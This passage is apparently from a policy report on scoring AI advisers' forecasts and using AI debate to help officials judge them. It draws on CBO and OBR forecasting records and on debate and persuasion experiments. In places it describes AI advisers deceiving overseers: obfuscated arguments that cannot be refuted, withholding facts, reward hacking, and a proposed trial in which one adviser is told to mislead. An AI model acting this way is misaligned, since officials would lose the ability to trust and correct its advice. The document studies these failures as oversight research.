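The CBO (2026) found that its June 2024 projection for the 2025 financial year, adjusted for later laws, was 6% too low for revenue and 2% too low for spending. The revenue error was about the same as its average since 1983, and the spending error was slightly smaller than normal. President Trump's tariffs caused more than a third of the revenue error. The CBO had assumed that tariff rates would stay the same, as its rules require, and expected $76 billion from customs duties, but the government collected $195 billion.

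The CBO's estimates for individual laws can miss by far more. Medicare Part D, which pays for older Americans' prescription drugs, is a rare case that can be checked, because it was a new programme with its own accounts. In 2003 the CBO projected that it would cost $552 billion through 2013. Elmendorf later put the figure at $358 billion, about 35% less. The CBO had assumed that drug spending would keep growing faster than its long-term trend, but growth slowed before the programme started.

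The OBR has been weakest at forecasting productivity, or output per hour worked. For years after 2010 it expected productivity growth to return to its rate before the financial crisis, about 2% a year, but it did not. The OBR cut its assumption sharply in 2017 and again in November 2025, when it went from 1.3% to 1.0%, according to Sengezer's *UK's OBR*. City AM's *OBR hands Rachel Reeves first damning pre-Budget report on UK economy* reported that the OBR had acknowledged in July 2025 that it tended to overestimate growth by 0.7 percentage points over five years.

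Then the official statistics changed. The Resolution Foundation's *Revision of labour* reports that a new way of calculating working hours suggests productivity grew twice as fast between 2007 and 2019 as previously thought. The OBR's early forecasts may therefore have been less wrong than they looked. An office that scores an AI adviser would need to decide in advance which release of each statistic to use.

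Governments' own budget forecasts tend to be too optimistic. The economist Jeffrey Frankel found in 2011 that official forecasts in 33 countries overestimated the budget balance by an average of 0.2% of GDP one year ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues reported in 2019 that countries with an independent fiscal council had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts, and complied better with their own fiscal rules. They used International Monetary Fund data that listed councils in 39 countries. The comparison cannot show that the councils caused the improvement, because a government that already wants honest forecasts is more likely to create a council.

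A recent American example fits Frankel's pattern. The White House's economic advisers projected growth of about 4% a year from 2025 to 2028, but actual growth was around 2.5% in the 2025 financial year and 2.2% in 2026 (CRFB's *Trump CEA Projections Tracker*). CRFB, a think tank that campaigns for lower deficits, warns that such a gap does not prove a forecast was bad, because much else changed too.

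### How much leaders care about the score

Scoring bodies can influence decisions. In June 2017 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a Senate bill to replace Barack Obama's health law would leave 22 million more people without insurance by 2026. Senator Susan Collins cited the CBO's analysis that evening when she announced that she would vote against taking up the bill.

British chancellors plan their budgets around the OBR's forecast, which determines whether they are on course to meet their own fiscal rules. In October 2026 the OBR forecast that John Healey would meet his main target with £15 billion to spare, down from £23.6 billion in March (Investment Week's *OBR cuts fiscal headroom to £15bn by 2029/30 after Middle East shock* (2026)). In its summary, the OBR calls the margin small relative to the risks around the forecast (Hall-Strutt (2026), in *Rising energy prices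 and interest rates drive higher government borrowing*). Even the £22 billion margin of November 2025 gave only a 59% chance of meeting the target. Chancellors who change taxes by billions to keep a small margin are responding to a number the OBR itself considers very uncertain.

A scorer's influence also makes politicians more likely to attack it. When the OBR prepared to lower its productivity forecast, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, complained that it was "choosing this moment", and a Labour MP suggested that its reasons were political. Starmer had already objected that the OBR did not count any change in behaviour from his welfare reforms.

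On 26 November 2025 the OBR's report appeared online before Reeves had given her budget speech, revealing the main measures. The OBR apologised and blamed a "technical error", according to The Independent's *Budget ‘papers over cracks’, say economists as UK growth forecasts downgraded*. Its chairman, Richard Hughes, resigned within days. LBC's *Jonathan Haskel chosen to be next head of UK fiscal watchdog* reports that Reeves nominated Haskel, a former Bank of England rate-setter, in June 2026. Hughes resigned over a mistake that anybody could understand, whereas nobody had lost their job over seven years of optimistic productivity forecasts.

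MPs then looked at the forecasts too. The Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), published in September, followed an inquiry into the OBR's performance, independence and role in budget-making. In November, the chancellor approved the OBR's two nominees to the board that protects its independence (ABC Money's *Chancellor approves Jayne Almond and Ciaran Martin for OBR oversight board* (2026)). The Treasury Committee can veto the choice of chairman. A body scoring the minister's AI adviser would need at least this much protection from her.

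### Leaders who go round the scorer

On 23 September 2022 the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without an OBR forecast. The OBR had prepared a draft and offered to update it, but the government did not accept. Sterling fell to a record low against the dollar, the government's borrowing costs jumped, and the Bank of England bought government bonds to protect pension funds. Liz Truss, the prime minister, dismissed Kwarteng three weeks after his announcement and resigned six days later. The missing forecast was only part of the problem, because investors also disliked the tax cuts themselves, but it left the government without independent figures to reassure them.

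Since Parliament changed the law in 2024, the OBR must assess any announced measures worth more than about 1% of GDP, even if the government doesn't request an assessment. The law exempts temporary responses to emergencies. A bank guarantee announced on a Sunday night would probably fall under that exemption, so the OBR might not have to assess the decision that most needs an outside check.

In 2025 Republicans in the US Senate got round the CBO's usual way of scoring their tax bill while still having the CBO score it. They wanted to make permanent the 2017 tax cuts, most of which were about to expire. They were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass by a simple majority but does not allow it to increase deficits after the period it covers, in this case ten years. The CBO's usual baseline assumes that temporary tax cuts will end on schedule. Against that baseline,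 the Senate bill would have added nearly $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025).

Lindsey Graham, the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, chose a baseline that assumed the tax cuts would continue. The CBO (2025) estimated that the same bill would reduce deficits by $507.6 billion against that baseline. The choice of baseline accounted for the whole difference of about $3.8 trillion between the two estimates.

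A committee spokesperson said that section 312 of the budget law gave Graham this power (Deseret News, 2025). The presiding senator ruled that he had to rely on the committee's figures (The Hill, *Graham claims sole authority to decide if GOP megabill complies*), and the Senate upheld the ruling by 53 votes to 47 (Senate Periodical Press Gallery, 2025). The CBO could not prevent this because its estimates are only advisory. But it published both figures, and its director gave the two results for the tax section in a short letter to the committee's senior Democrat (Swagel, 2025, *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance, Within an Amendment*).

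A finance ministry could do the same with an AI forecast. If its baseline assumed that the state would repay depositors anyway, the guarantee would appear to cost nothing. The scoring body would have to set the baseline itself, preferably before any bank was in trouble.

### A scoring body for an AI adviser

Scoring AI advice would require the same steps in a stricter order. Before a minister decides, her officials would send the scoring body every forecast the AI adviser made on the question, including those for options she might reject. Each forecast would include a probability, a date, the model version, and the evidence that would settle it. Once the outcome was known, the body would score each forecast and publish the results alongside the scores of human officials who had answered the same questions.

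Publishing a forecast of a panic could start one, so the scoring body could instead publish a hash, a short code calculated from the text. Nobody can read the forecast from the code, but changing even one word of the forecast would produce a different code. After the crisis, the body could release the text, and anyone could use the code to confirm that it was the original.

For the bank, the record might look like this:

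| Forecast made on Saturday | When anyone can check it |
|---|---|
| How much customers will withdraw by midnight | Sunday morning |
| What other banks will pay to borrow on Monday | Monday |
| What a guarantee will cost taxpayers | After several years |
| Whether other banks will fail if the minister refuses | Never, if she signs |

The third forecast can change greatly before it settles. In March 2010 the CBO estimated that the American bank rescue programme would cost $109 billion. It lowered the estimate to $25 billion that November, and its later estimates settled near $31 billion.

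The body would also have to choose a scoring rule, because a bad one rewards exaggeration. Suppose the adviser believes that the chance of heavy withdrawals is 60%. The obvious method is to count an outcome as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and penalise the adviser by the distance between its forecast and the outcome. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, squares that distance. These are the penalties the adviser could expect on average, where lower is better:

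| What the adviser reports | Plain distance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 60%, its real view | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

An adviser does best under the Brier score by reporting the probability it believes, whereas under plain distance it does best by claiming to be certain. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. If the adviser believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*, its expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*.

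Another proper rule scores the logarithm of the probability that the adviser gave to what actually happened. It penalizes misplaced certainty much more harshly, and an adviser that gave a financial panic zero probability would receive an infinite penalty if one occurred. That may suit a finance ministry, for which confident mistakes are the most dangerous. Neither rule makes an adviser honest if the adviser or its developer has goals that outweigh the score.

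### AI forecasters against human ones

Researchers already use the Brier score to compare AI systems with people. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, asks only about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have read the answers. In October 2025 the institute reported a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081 for superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments, and 0.101 for the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It projected from the trend that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

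Tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus had similar results. Professional forecasters clearly beat the best bots in the spring of 2025. That summer, an AI system from Mantic, a British start-up, finished eighth among more than 500 entrants in a contest open to people.

These results predate the models of 2026, which are much stronger on most tests, so any remaining gap between models and superforecasters is probably small. But matching superforecasters would not make an adviser superhuman. Many ForecastBench questions are also about whether a published number, such as a share price or a temperature, will be higher by a certain date, and few resemble a choice between two policies.

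### How many forecasts a verdict takes

Track records were the most promising of the evidence that Goldman thought a novice could use, but they need to be long. Suppose the ministry's human forecasters are right 70% of the time, and the scoring body wants to know whether a new adviser is right 80% of the time or merely as good as they are. It accepts a 5% risk of approving an adviser that is only as good, and wants an 80% chance of approving one that really is better. It then needs about 119 forecasts with known outcomes, none of which depends on another:

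*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 119

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The body would approve an adviser that got at least 92 of the 119 right. An adviser that is right 70% of the time would average about 83 and would reach 92 by luck about one time in 20. An adviser that is right 80% of the time would average about 95 and would pass about four times in five.

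The number of forecasts needed to tell two forecasters apart depends heavily on the difference in their accuracy. It takes only about 14 to distinguish an adviser that is right 90% of the time from a minister who is right 60% of the time, but about 280 to distinguish that adviser from a rival that is right 85% of the time. Scoring probabilities instead of counting right answers uses more of the information in each forecast, which can reduce these numbers, but two or three cases would still be too few.

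A government that decided on a bank guarantee every two years would need 238 years to accumulate 119 decisions. Twenty governments sharing one adviser would need about 12 years, if the developer left the model unchanged for that long. But bank failures come in waves, and an adviser that misjudges one failure in a crisis will probably misjudge the others. If failures came in groups of five and the adviser's errors had a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the 20 governments would need three times as many decisions, which would take about 36 years.

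A short record is more useful for detecting an adviser that performs far worse than claimed. If a developer says its system is right 90% of the time, the chance that it would get 12 or fewer of its first 20 forecasts right is less than one in a thousand. After such a result, the body could not say how good the adviser was, but the minister would have a strong reason to suspend it.

### Forecasts that never settle, and questions that are too small

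Elmendorf's difficulty, that nobody can know what would have happened without a law, is worse for an AI adviser whose advice governments follow. Suppose it forecasts a 60% chance of a panic at each of 50 failing banks and a 5% chance at each of 50 others. If a guarantee costs €2 billion and a panic costs €20 billion, as before, ministers guarantee the first 50 banks and refuse the rest. Whether a panic was coming can be observed only at the refused banks. If the 5% forecast was accurate, two or three of them have panics and the adviser's record looks excellent. But the true chance at the first 50 banks could also have been 5%. Governments would then have spent €100 billion to avoid about €50 billion of damage, and scoring the forecasts would not reveal it.

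Forecasts that can be checked whatever the minister does, such as Saturday's withdrawals, help only if skill at them carries over to larger questions, and the CBO's experience suggests caution. OpenTheBooks' *Scoring the Score Keepers*, from a group that campaigns for spending transparency, argues that the CBO's routine forecasts have been generally reliable but its estimates for landmark laws far off. The group exaggerates in at least one case, listing the 2009 stimulus law as a big miss. According to Elmendorf, spending under that law through 2012 was only 6.5% above the estimate, and transport spending was within about 1%. Part D is a better example of a miss, because the CBO had to guess how a whole market would behave under a programme that did not exist yet.

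A scoring body could group an adviser's forecasts by how much money was at stake, or by how much the situation differed from past ones, to check whether accuracy falls on larger or more unusual questions. If it fell steadily, MPs would know not to rely on the adviser's average accuracy for a bank rescue. If it did not fall, that would be only mild reassurance, because the group with the most money at stake would still contain very few cases.

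Legislators have asked for something similar from human scorers. A bill by Representative Barr would require the CBO to keep reviewing what major laws actually cost. The National Taxpayers Union, which supports the bill, concedes that such reviews could be difficult because many other things affect the outcome.

The scoring body might also have to use AI, because outcomes can be hard to judge. A simple program can compare Saturday's withdrawals with a forecast, but estimating how much of a bank's recovery was due to the guarantee takes a model of the banking system. If the best model is an AI system, it would need checking too. The body could publicly score that system on questions whose answers become known. Alternatively, it could accept only questions that a clerk could answer from published records. Its verdicts would then be easy to trust, but they would cover only matters like withdrawals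 and borrowing costs, and would not settle whether the minister should have signed.

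## Do rival AI advisers arguing before officials help them decide well?

A scoring body can report how an AI adviser's earlier forecasts turned out, but the finance minister still has to decide what to do about a particular bank over a weekend. Some researchers would have a second AI system argue against the first while she listens. She might notice which argument fails to answer the other's objections, even though she could not have written either. In this method, called AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers proposed it as a way to train AI systems and have since tested it on hundreds of people, but the tests did not include ministers.

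### The rules, and why a liar should lose

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described a game for two AI agents and a human judge. Both agents see the same question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge decides which agent said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, so each agent has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The agents may give the same answer, and an agent that shows that nobody can answer the question with confidence should win.

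In their example, Alice and Bob advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know anything about passports beforehand, and hears only the line of argument on which the two still disagree.

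Similarly, suppose one adviser says that the failing bank will bring down others because they share the same large depositors, and its rival replies that those depositors cannot withdraw their money for 90 days. An official can check the reply by reading the deposit contracts, but no document would settle a disagreement about how nervous the depositors are.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues said people would have to test. If the claim is true, agents trained through debate should learn to be honest, and developers could then use them without holding a debate each time. Training can tolerate some random wrong verdicts because it averages over many debates, but a minister who used a single debate to decide about a bank would not have that protection.

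### What the mathematical result assumes

Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a result from the theory of computation. NP contains the problems whose answers a computer can check quickly when given the right evidence, such as the factors of a large number. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and mathematicians believe but have not proved that it is much larger. A judge who watches two agents debate perfectly can handle any problem in PSPACE, whereas a judge who checks one agent's answers can handle problems in NP.

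Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 168 primes below 1,000. If Alice claims there are 170, she must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If she correctly puts 95 in the lower half, she has to claim 75 in the upper half, which has only 73. Bob points to the upper half, and she has to split it again. After about ten rounds, she is left with a false claim about a single number, which the judge can check. For primes below a trillion, the debate would take about 40 rounds.

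The result assumes that the agents have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake on the small final step. Irving and colleagues called it only an analogy. They also noted that debating a simulation works only if the simulation involves no chance, which rules out most models of a bank panic. A debate also cannot settle whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin, and nobody can observe whether a panic would have happened without a guarantee.

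### Arguments too tangled to refute

Real agents have limited computing power, which a dishonest debater can exploit. In experiments that the researcher Beth Barnes described in 2020, a debater could break an easy question into parts so difficult that neither side could find the mistake, even if both knew there was one. An honest opponent then could not point to a specific error. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a version of debate that an honest debater with limited computing power can win, but the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form a person could judge. For a superhuman forecast, that argument might be impossibly long.

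*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two agents different jobs. The prover breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each claim a probability. The prover then picks one claim and says its probability is too high or too low, and they debate that claim the same way until they reach something a person can judge. The estimator no longer has to find the mistake. If an argument is so tangled that nobody can find its flaw, the estimator can give its claims low probabilities, and the prover will be unable to show that any of those probabilities is wrong.

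Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover with similar computing power. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its parts. Suppose a forecast is right only if 100 independent steps all hold. If each step has a 99.9% chance of holding, the forecast has about a 90% chance of being right, but at 99% per step, it has only about a 37% chance. Few people could say whether a step's chance was closer to 99% or 99.9%, so the procedure rejects the argument even if it is correct. The researchers have since corrected an error in how an earlier version of the proof defined stability.

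Rejecting doubtful arguments is a cautious rule when training an AI system. It helps the minister less, because refusing the guarantee for lack of a stable argument could cause the panic. She would need to apply the same rule to the case for refusing, and the arguments on both sides might fail.

### What happened when people judged debates

Debate has produced its best results in tests where the debaters could quote evidence that the judges could not see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI debaters argue over questions about science-fiction stories. The judges could not read the stories, but a tool confirmed whether each quotation was genuine. The 21 trained and screened human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a single AI system argued for an answer that was wrong half the time, and 60%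 with no help. People who had read the story could answer about 89% of such questions correctly.

Persuasive debaters also led AI judges to more accurate verdicts in this test, while persuasive single advisers led them to less accurate ones. The single-adviser result is relevant to the minister because someone deciding whether to accept one AI system's answer is in that position, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out.

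Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of questions, including mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser on all nine tasks. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave it little or no advantage over answering alone. On tasks where the article was hidden from the judge, judges did better with a debate than without help, but no better than judges who could read the article. This suggests that when an adviser relies on a document, officials should ask for the document first.

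*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on questions where people already held strong views. In the study, 68 judges, half with mainstream views of COVID-19 and half sceptical, decided whether claims about the disease were true. The AI systems could cite scientific sources. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was 15 percentage points among mainstream judges. Among sceptics it was under 5 points, which could easily be chance. The judges were also overconfident. After a debate, their Brier score was 0.231, only a little better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

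*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments closer to the minister's situation. They involved 507 people and covered little-known scientific and technological developments, with participants chosen so that about half began with a false general belief. The debaters knew more than the judges but had no hidden text to quote. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and did not improve after hearing a single adviser. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the percentages imply only about 92 judges, which makes 57.6% hard to distinguish from random guessing.

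| Test | What the debaters had that the judges lacked | Accuracy without and with one AI adviser | Accuracy without and with a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | The story, with verified quotations | 60%, 78% | 60%, 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Scientific sources to cite | 61%, 60% | 63%, 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Greater knowledge, but no private text | 51%, 49% | 41%, 58% |

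The tests differ in many other ways, including their models and judges, so hidden facts may not explain the whole pattern. But *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also observes that most of the positive findings come from tests in which the judge could not see the reference material. Even the test by Carro and colleagues used factual questions with known answers, because researchers need a known answer to mark a verdict. In none of these tests did anyone have to weigh taxpayers' money against depositors' savings.

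Carro and colleagues found that several judges did better than one. Combining the judges' votes and giving more weight to confident votes raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having the judges discuss the debate before voting didn't raise accuracy further. AI judges were less reliable. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

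Debate may also help less as advisers improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight game. Debate did best at a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. The evidence for using debate to train models is more encouraging. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that it made models less likely to score highly without doing the task properly. But according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no known documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

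### Persuasion without truth

An adviser that argues well could persuade officials of the wrong position. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader about British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the topics and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did.

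The AI systems' advantage came from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how much opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. Whether people thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

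Those people had no rival AI system to point out the errors, so the study suggests a risk in relying on a single adviser but doesn't test debate. It also measured attitudes, and the AI systems' effect on them fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people questioned again five to ten months later. A minister who has to decide within days would do so long before the effect faded that much.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI systems arguing for true and false answers were equally persuasive to people who were unsure. False arguments were less persuasive than true ones only to people who were already confident of the truth. The minister would be unsure about a bank panic, so the true argument may be no more convincing than the false one.

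Having an opponent reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective stories. When one side used misleading rhetoric, verdicts moved towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The study included only debates in which the rhetoric had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary debates may mislead people less. The human judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Those who said they had relied on physical evidence did better than the rest, but they may simply have been more careful.

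### When competing advocates bring out the truth

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts modelled a decision-maker who depends on advisers with a stake in the decision. The advisers can withhold facts but cannot lie, because others can verify whatever they report. If their interests are sufficiently opposed, any fact that matters will help one of them, who will reveal it. Even a naive decision-maker then chooses as well as if she knew everything.

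Forecasts of a panic do not meet the first condition, since nobody can verify on Saturday night that the probability is 60%. The advisers' interests may also not be opposed. Suppose both AI developers have large deposits at the failing bank, and a foreign bank might buy it, but the sale would tie up those deposits for months. Both advisers might then leave out the sale, and the minister would hear them argue over two worse options.

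Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked who would look for the facts in the first place. Suppose a government must decide whether to raise the limit on deposit insurance, lower it or leave it alone. It pays an investigator €1,000 if her evidence justifies a change. Once she has found a strong reason to raise the limit, searching for a reason to lower it can only hurt her, because the two would cancel out and leave the limit unchanged. Paying her when nothing changes would reward her for doing no work. Two advocates, each paid if their own side wins, would both keep looking, but each may hide evidence that helps the other.

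Developers train AI advisers with rewards instead of paying them fees. If they reward an adviser for recommendations that officials accept, it might learn to stop looking once it has one convincing argument. A rival trained to find what it missed would help for the reason Dewatripont and Tirole gave. A single adviser told to write the best case for each option might do as well, but no published test seems to have compared the two approaches on policy questions.

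### Earlier attempts with human rivals

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George similarly argued that American presidents should hear competing advisers make their cases and not just receive an agreed recommendation. He said this requires advocates with comparable information, skill and influence, a president who takes part, and enough time. Equal skill is easy to arrange with AI, because a ministry can run the same model on both sides. Finding enough time would be harder if a bank failed over a weekend.

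In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz first proposed an institution, later known as the science court, to settle the factual part of public disputes. Experts on each side would question one another before scientists from neighbouring fields, who would rule on the facts and leave the policy to politicians. In the late 1970s Minnesota considered using one for a bitter dispute over a power line, but the two sides could not agree on what it should consider, and the court never sat. The proposal also depended on judges who could follow the evidence, and no scientist from a neighbouring field could follow a superhuman forecast.

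In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let panels of outside experts challenge the agency's estimates of Soviet forces. The best-known panel, Team B, led by the historian Richard Pipes, saw the same secret material as the agency but reached more alarming conclusions. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice the actual number. It even suggested that the lack of evidence for a new Soviet submarine-detection system might mean that the system was already in use.

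Officials had chosen panel members who took a gloomier view than the CIA did, so nobody was assigned to argue that the agency's estimates were too high. A later CIA review concluded that the agency had overstated the pace of Soviet nuclear modernisation throughout 1974 to 1986. The contest moved opinion away from the truth because both sides were wrong in the same direction and the panel's error was larger. A finance ministry could repeat this mistake by asking one AI adviser to argue for guaranteeing all of a bank's deposits and its rival to argue for guaranteeing the bondholders too.

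### Two advisers with the same blind spot

Like an extra AI checker, a rival adviser helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each of two advisers is wrong 10% of the time on a yes-or-no question, such as whether other banks will fail without a guarantee. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If half of each adviser's errors come from a shared cause and the rest are independent, both are wrong in about 5.3% of cases. The shared cause accounts for 5%, and the other 0.3% is coincidence.

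When two advisers are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, they give the same answer, so the official hears no disagreement. If each adviser is wrong 10% of the time, they disagree in 18 of every 100 cases when their errors are independent, but in only about 9.5 when half of their errors are shared. The official's final error rate then depends on how often she sides with the right adviser when they disagree.

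| How often she sides with the right adviser | Final errors if the advisers' errors are independent | Final errors if half are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 70% | 6.4% | 8.1% |
| 90% | 2.8% | 6.2% |
| 100% | 1% | 5.3% |

A second adviser therefore does not help an official who can only guess between the two. For an official who judges about as well as the people in the COVID-19 test, a second adviser removes more than a third of her errors when the advisers are independent and about a fifth when they are not.

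The ministry could avoid silent agreement by ordering one adviser to argue against the other every time, but following the verdicts could then make its decisions worse. Suppose the first adviser is right in 90 of 100 decisions, and a panel that hears the debate picks the right side 70% of the time, whichever adviser is arguing for it. The panel would reject the first adviser's recommendation 34 times, and only 7 of those rejections would be correct. A minister who obeyed the panel would be right 70 times instead of 90.

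Such a panel would have to be right more than 90% of the time to improve on following the adviser. Even the 88% that Khan and colleagues reported would fall just short. The panel's rejection still lowers the chance that the adviser is right from 90% to about 79%, which could be a good reason to check more facts before Sunday night, but not to do the opposite of what the adviser recommends.

### A hearing before a committee

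The minister could not hold a public debate on Saturday about whether a panic was coming, because the debate might start one. The committee could hold one after the guarantee, in private if necessary, to prepare its questions for her. It could also hold one long before any bank failed, on the general rule for guaranteeing deposits, when there would be time for the kind of argument George wanted. The experiments suggest some rules:

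1. **One file.** Officials give both advisers the same documents, including what the minister knew in confidence, and the MPs can read them too. A clerk checks every quotation.
2. **Separate recommendations first.** The advisers come from different developers, which declare any financial interest. Each submits a recommendation and a probability before seeing the other's. If they agree, the clerk tells the MPs, and one of them argues the opposite case anyway.
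3. **Short statements.** Each side writes three statements of at most 150 words, about the length that Khan and colleagues allowed. Both write at the same time, and half of the MPs read them in the reverse order.
4. **A search for other options.** A human official who supports neither side asks what both have left out, such as a sale to another bank.
5. **A fact to check.** Each adviser names the fact that would do most to change its recommendation, and the hearing stops while officials check it.
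6. **Separate verdicts.** Each MP writes down a verdict and a level of confidence before discussing the case with the others.

The minister would then answer questions about the strongest argument against her decision. MPs could ask why she thought the shared depositors mattered more than the 90-day limit on their withdrawals, and she could answer in her own words instead of only citing the adviser. But MPs still could not tell whether the forecast was right, and a minister could memorize the winning argument without being able to judge it.

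Party loyalty is a bigger risk here than in the experiments. Government MPs would want the guarantee to look wise and opposition MPs would want it to look reckless, and neither debater could alter those motives. Written verdicts would at least show whether anyone had changed their mind. The committee could also have a second panel, drawn by lot from the public, judge the same debate, and could then compare the two sets of verdicts.

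### A trial that could test it

A parliament could test the hearing on retired MPs and officials before relying on it. Bank supervisors hold confidential files on banks that nearly failed, and some of the questions in them now have definite answers, such as whether withdrawals passed a certain level by Sunday night. Staff would remove names and dates so that neither the panel members nor the AI systems could recognise the bank. They would then randomly assign each panel to see only the file, to see the file with one adviser's recommendation and track record, or to hold the full hearing.

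The most important comparison is between the hearing and the single recommendation. Most experiments on debate have assigned the single adviser a wrong answer half the time, which makes it easy to beat. In this trial the adviser would give its honest best answer, as a ministry's adviser normally would. If panels were right 80% of the time with a recommendation and 85% with a hearing, researchers would need about 900 verdicts in each of these two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need about 290 per group to have the same chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 80%. Both numbers would be higher if each panel judged several cases, because verdicts by the same people are not independent.

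In some cases, researchers could also give both advisers the same wrong figure for the bank's bad loans and leave the correct one in an appendix that the MPs could read. If few panels found the correct figure, committees would know to spend less time listening to AI advisers argue and more time reading the documents. In other cases, researchers would instruct one adviser to mislead the panel without inventing facts, and count how often it won.
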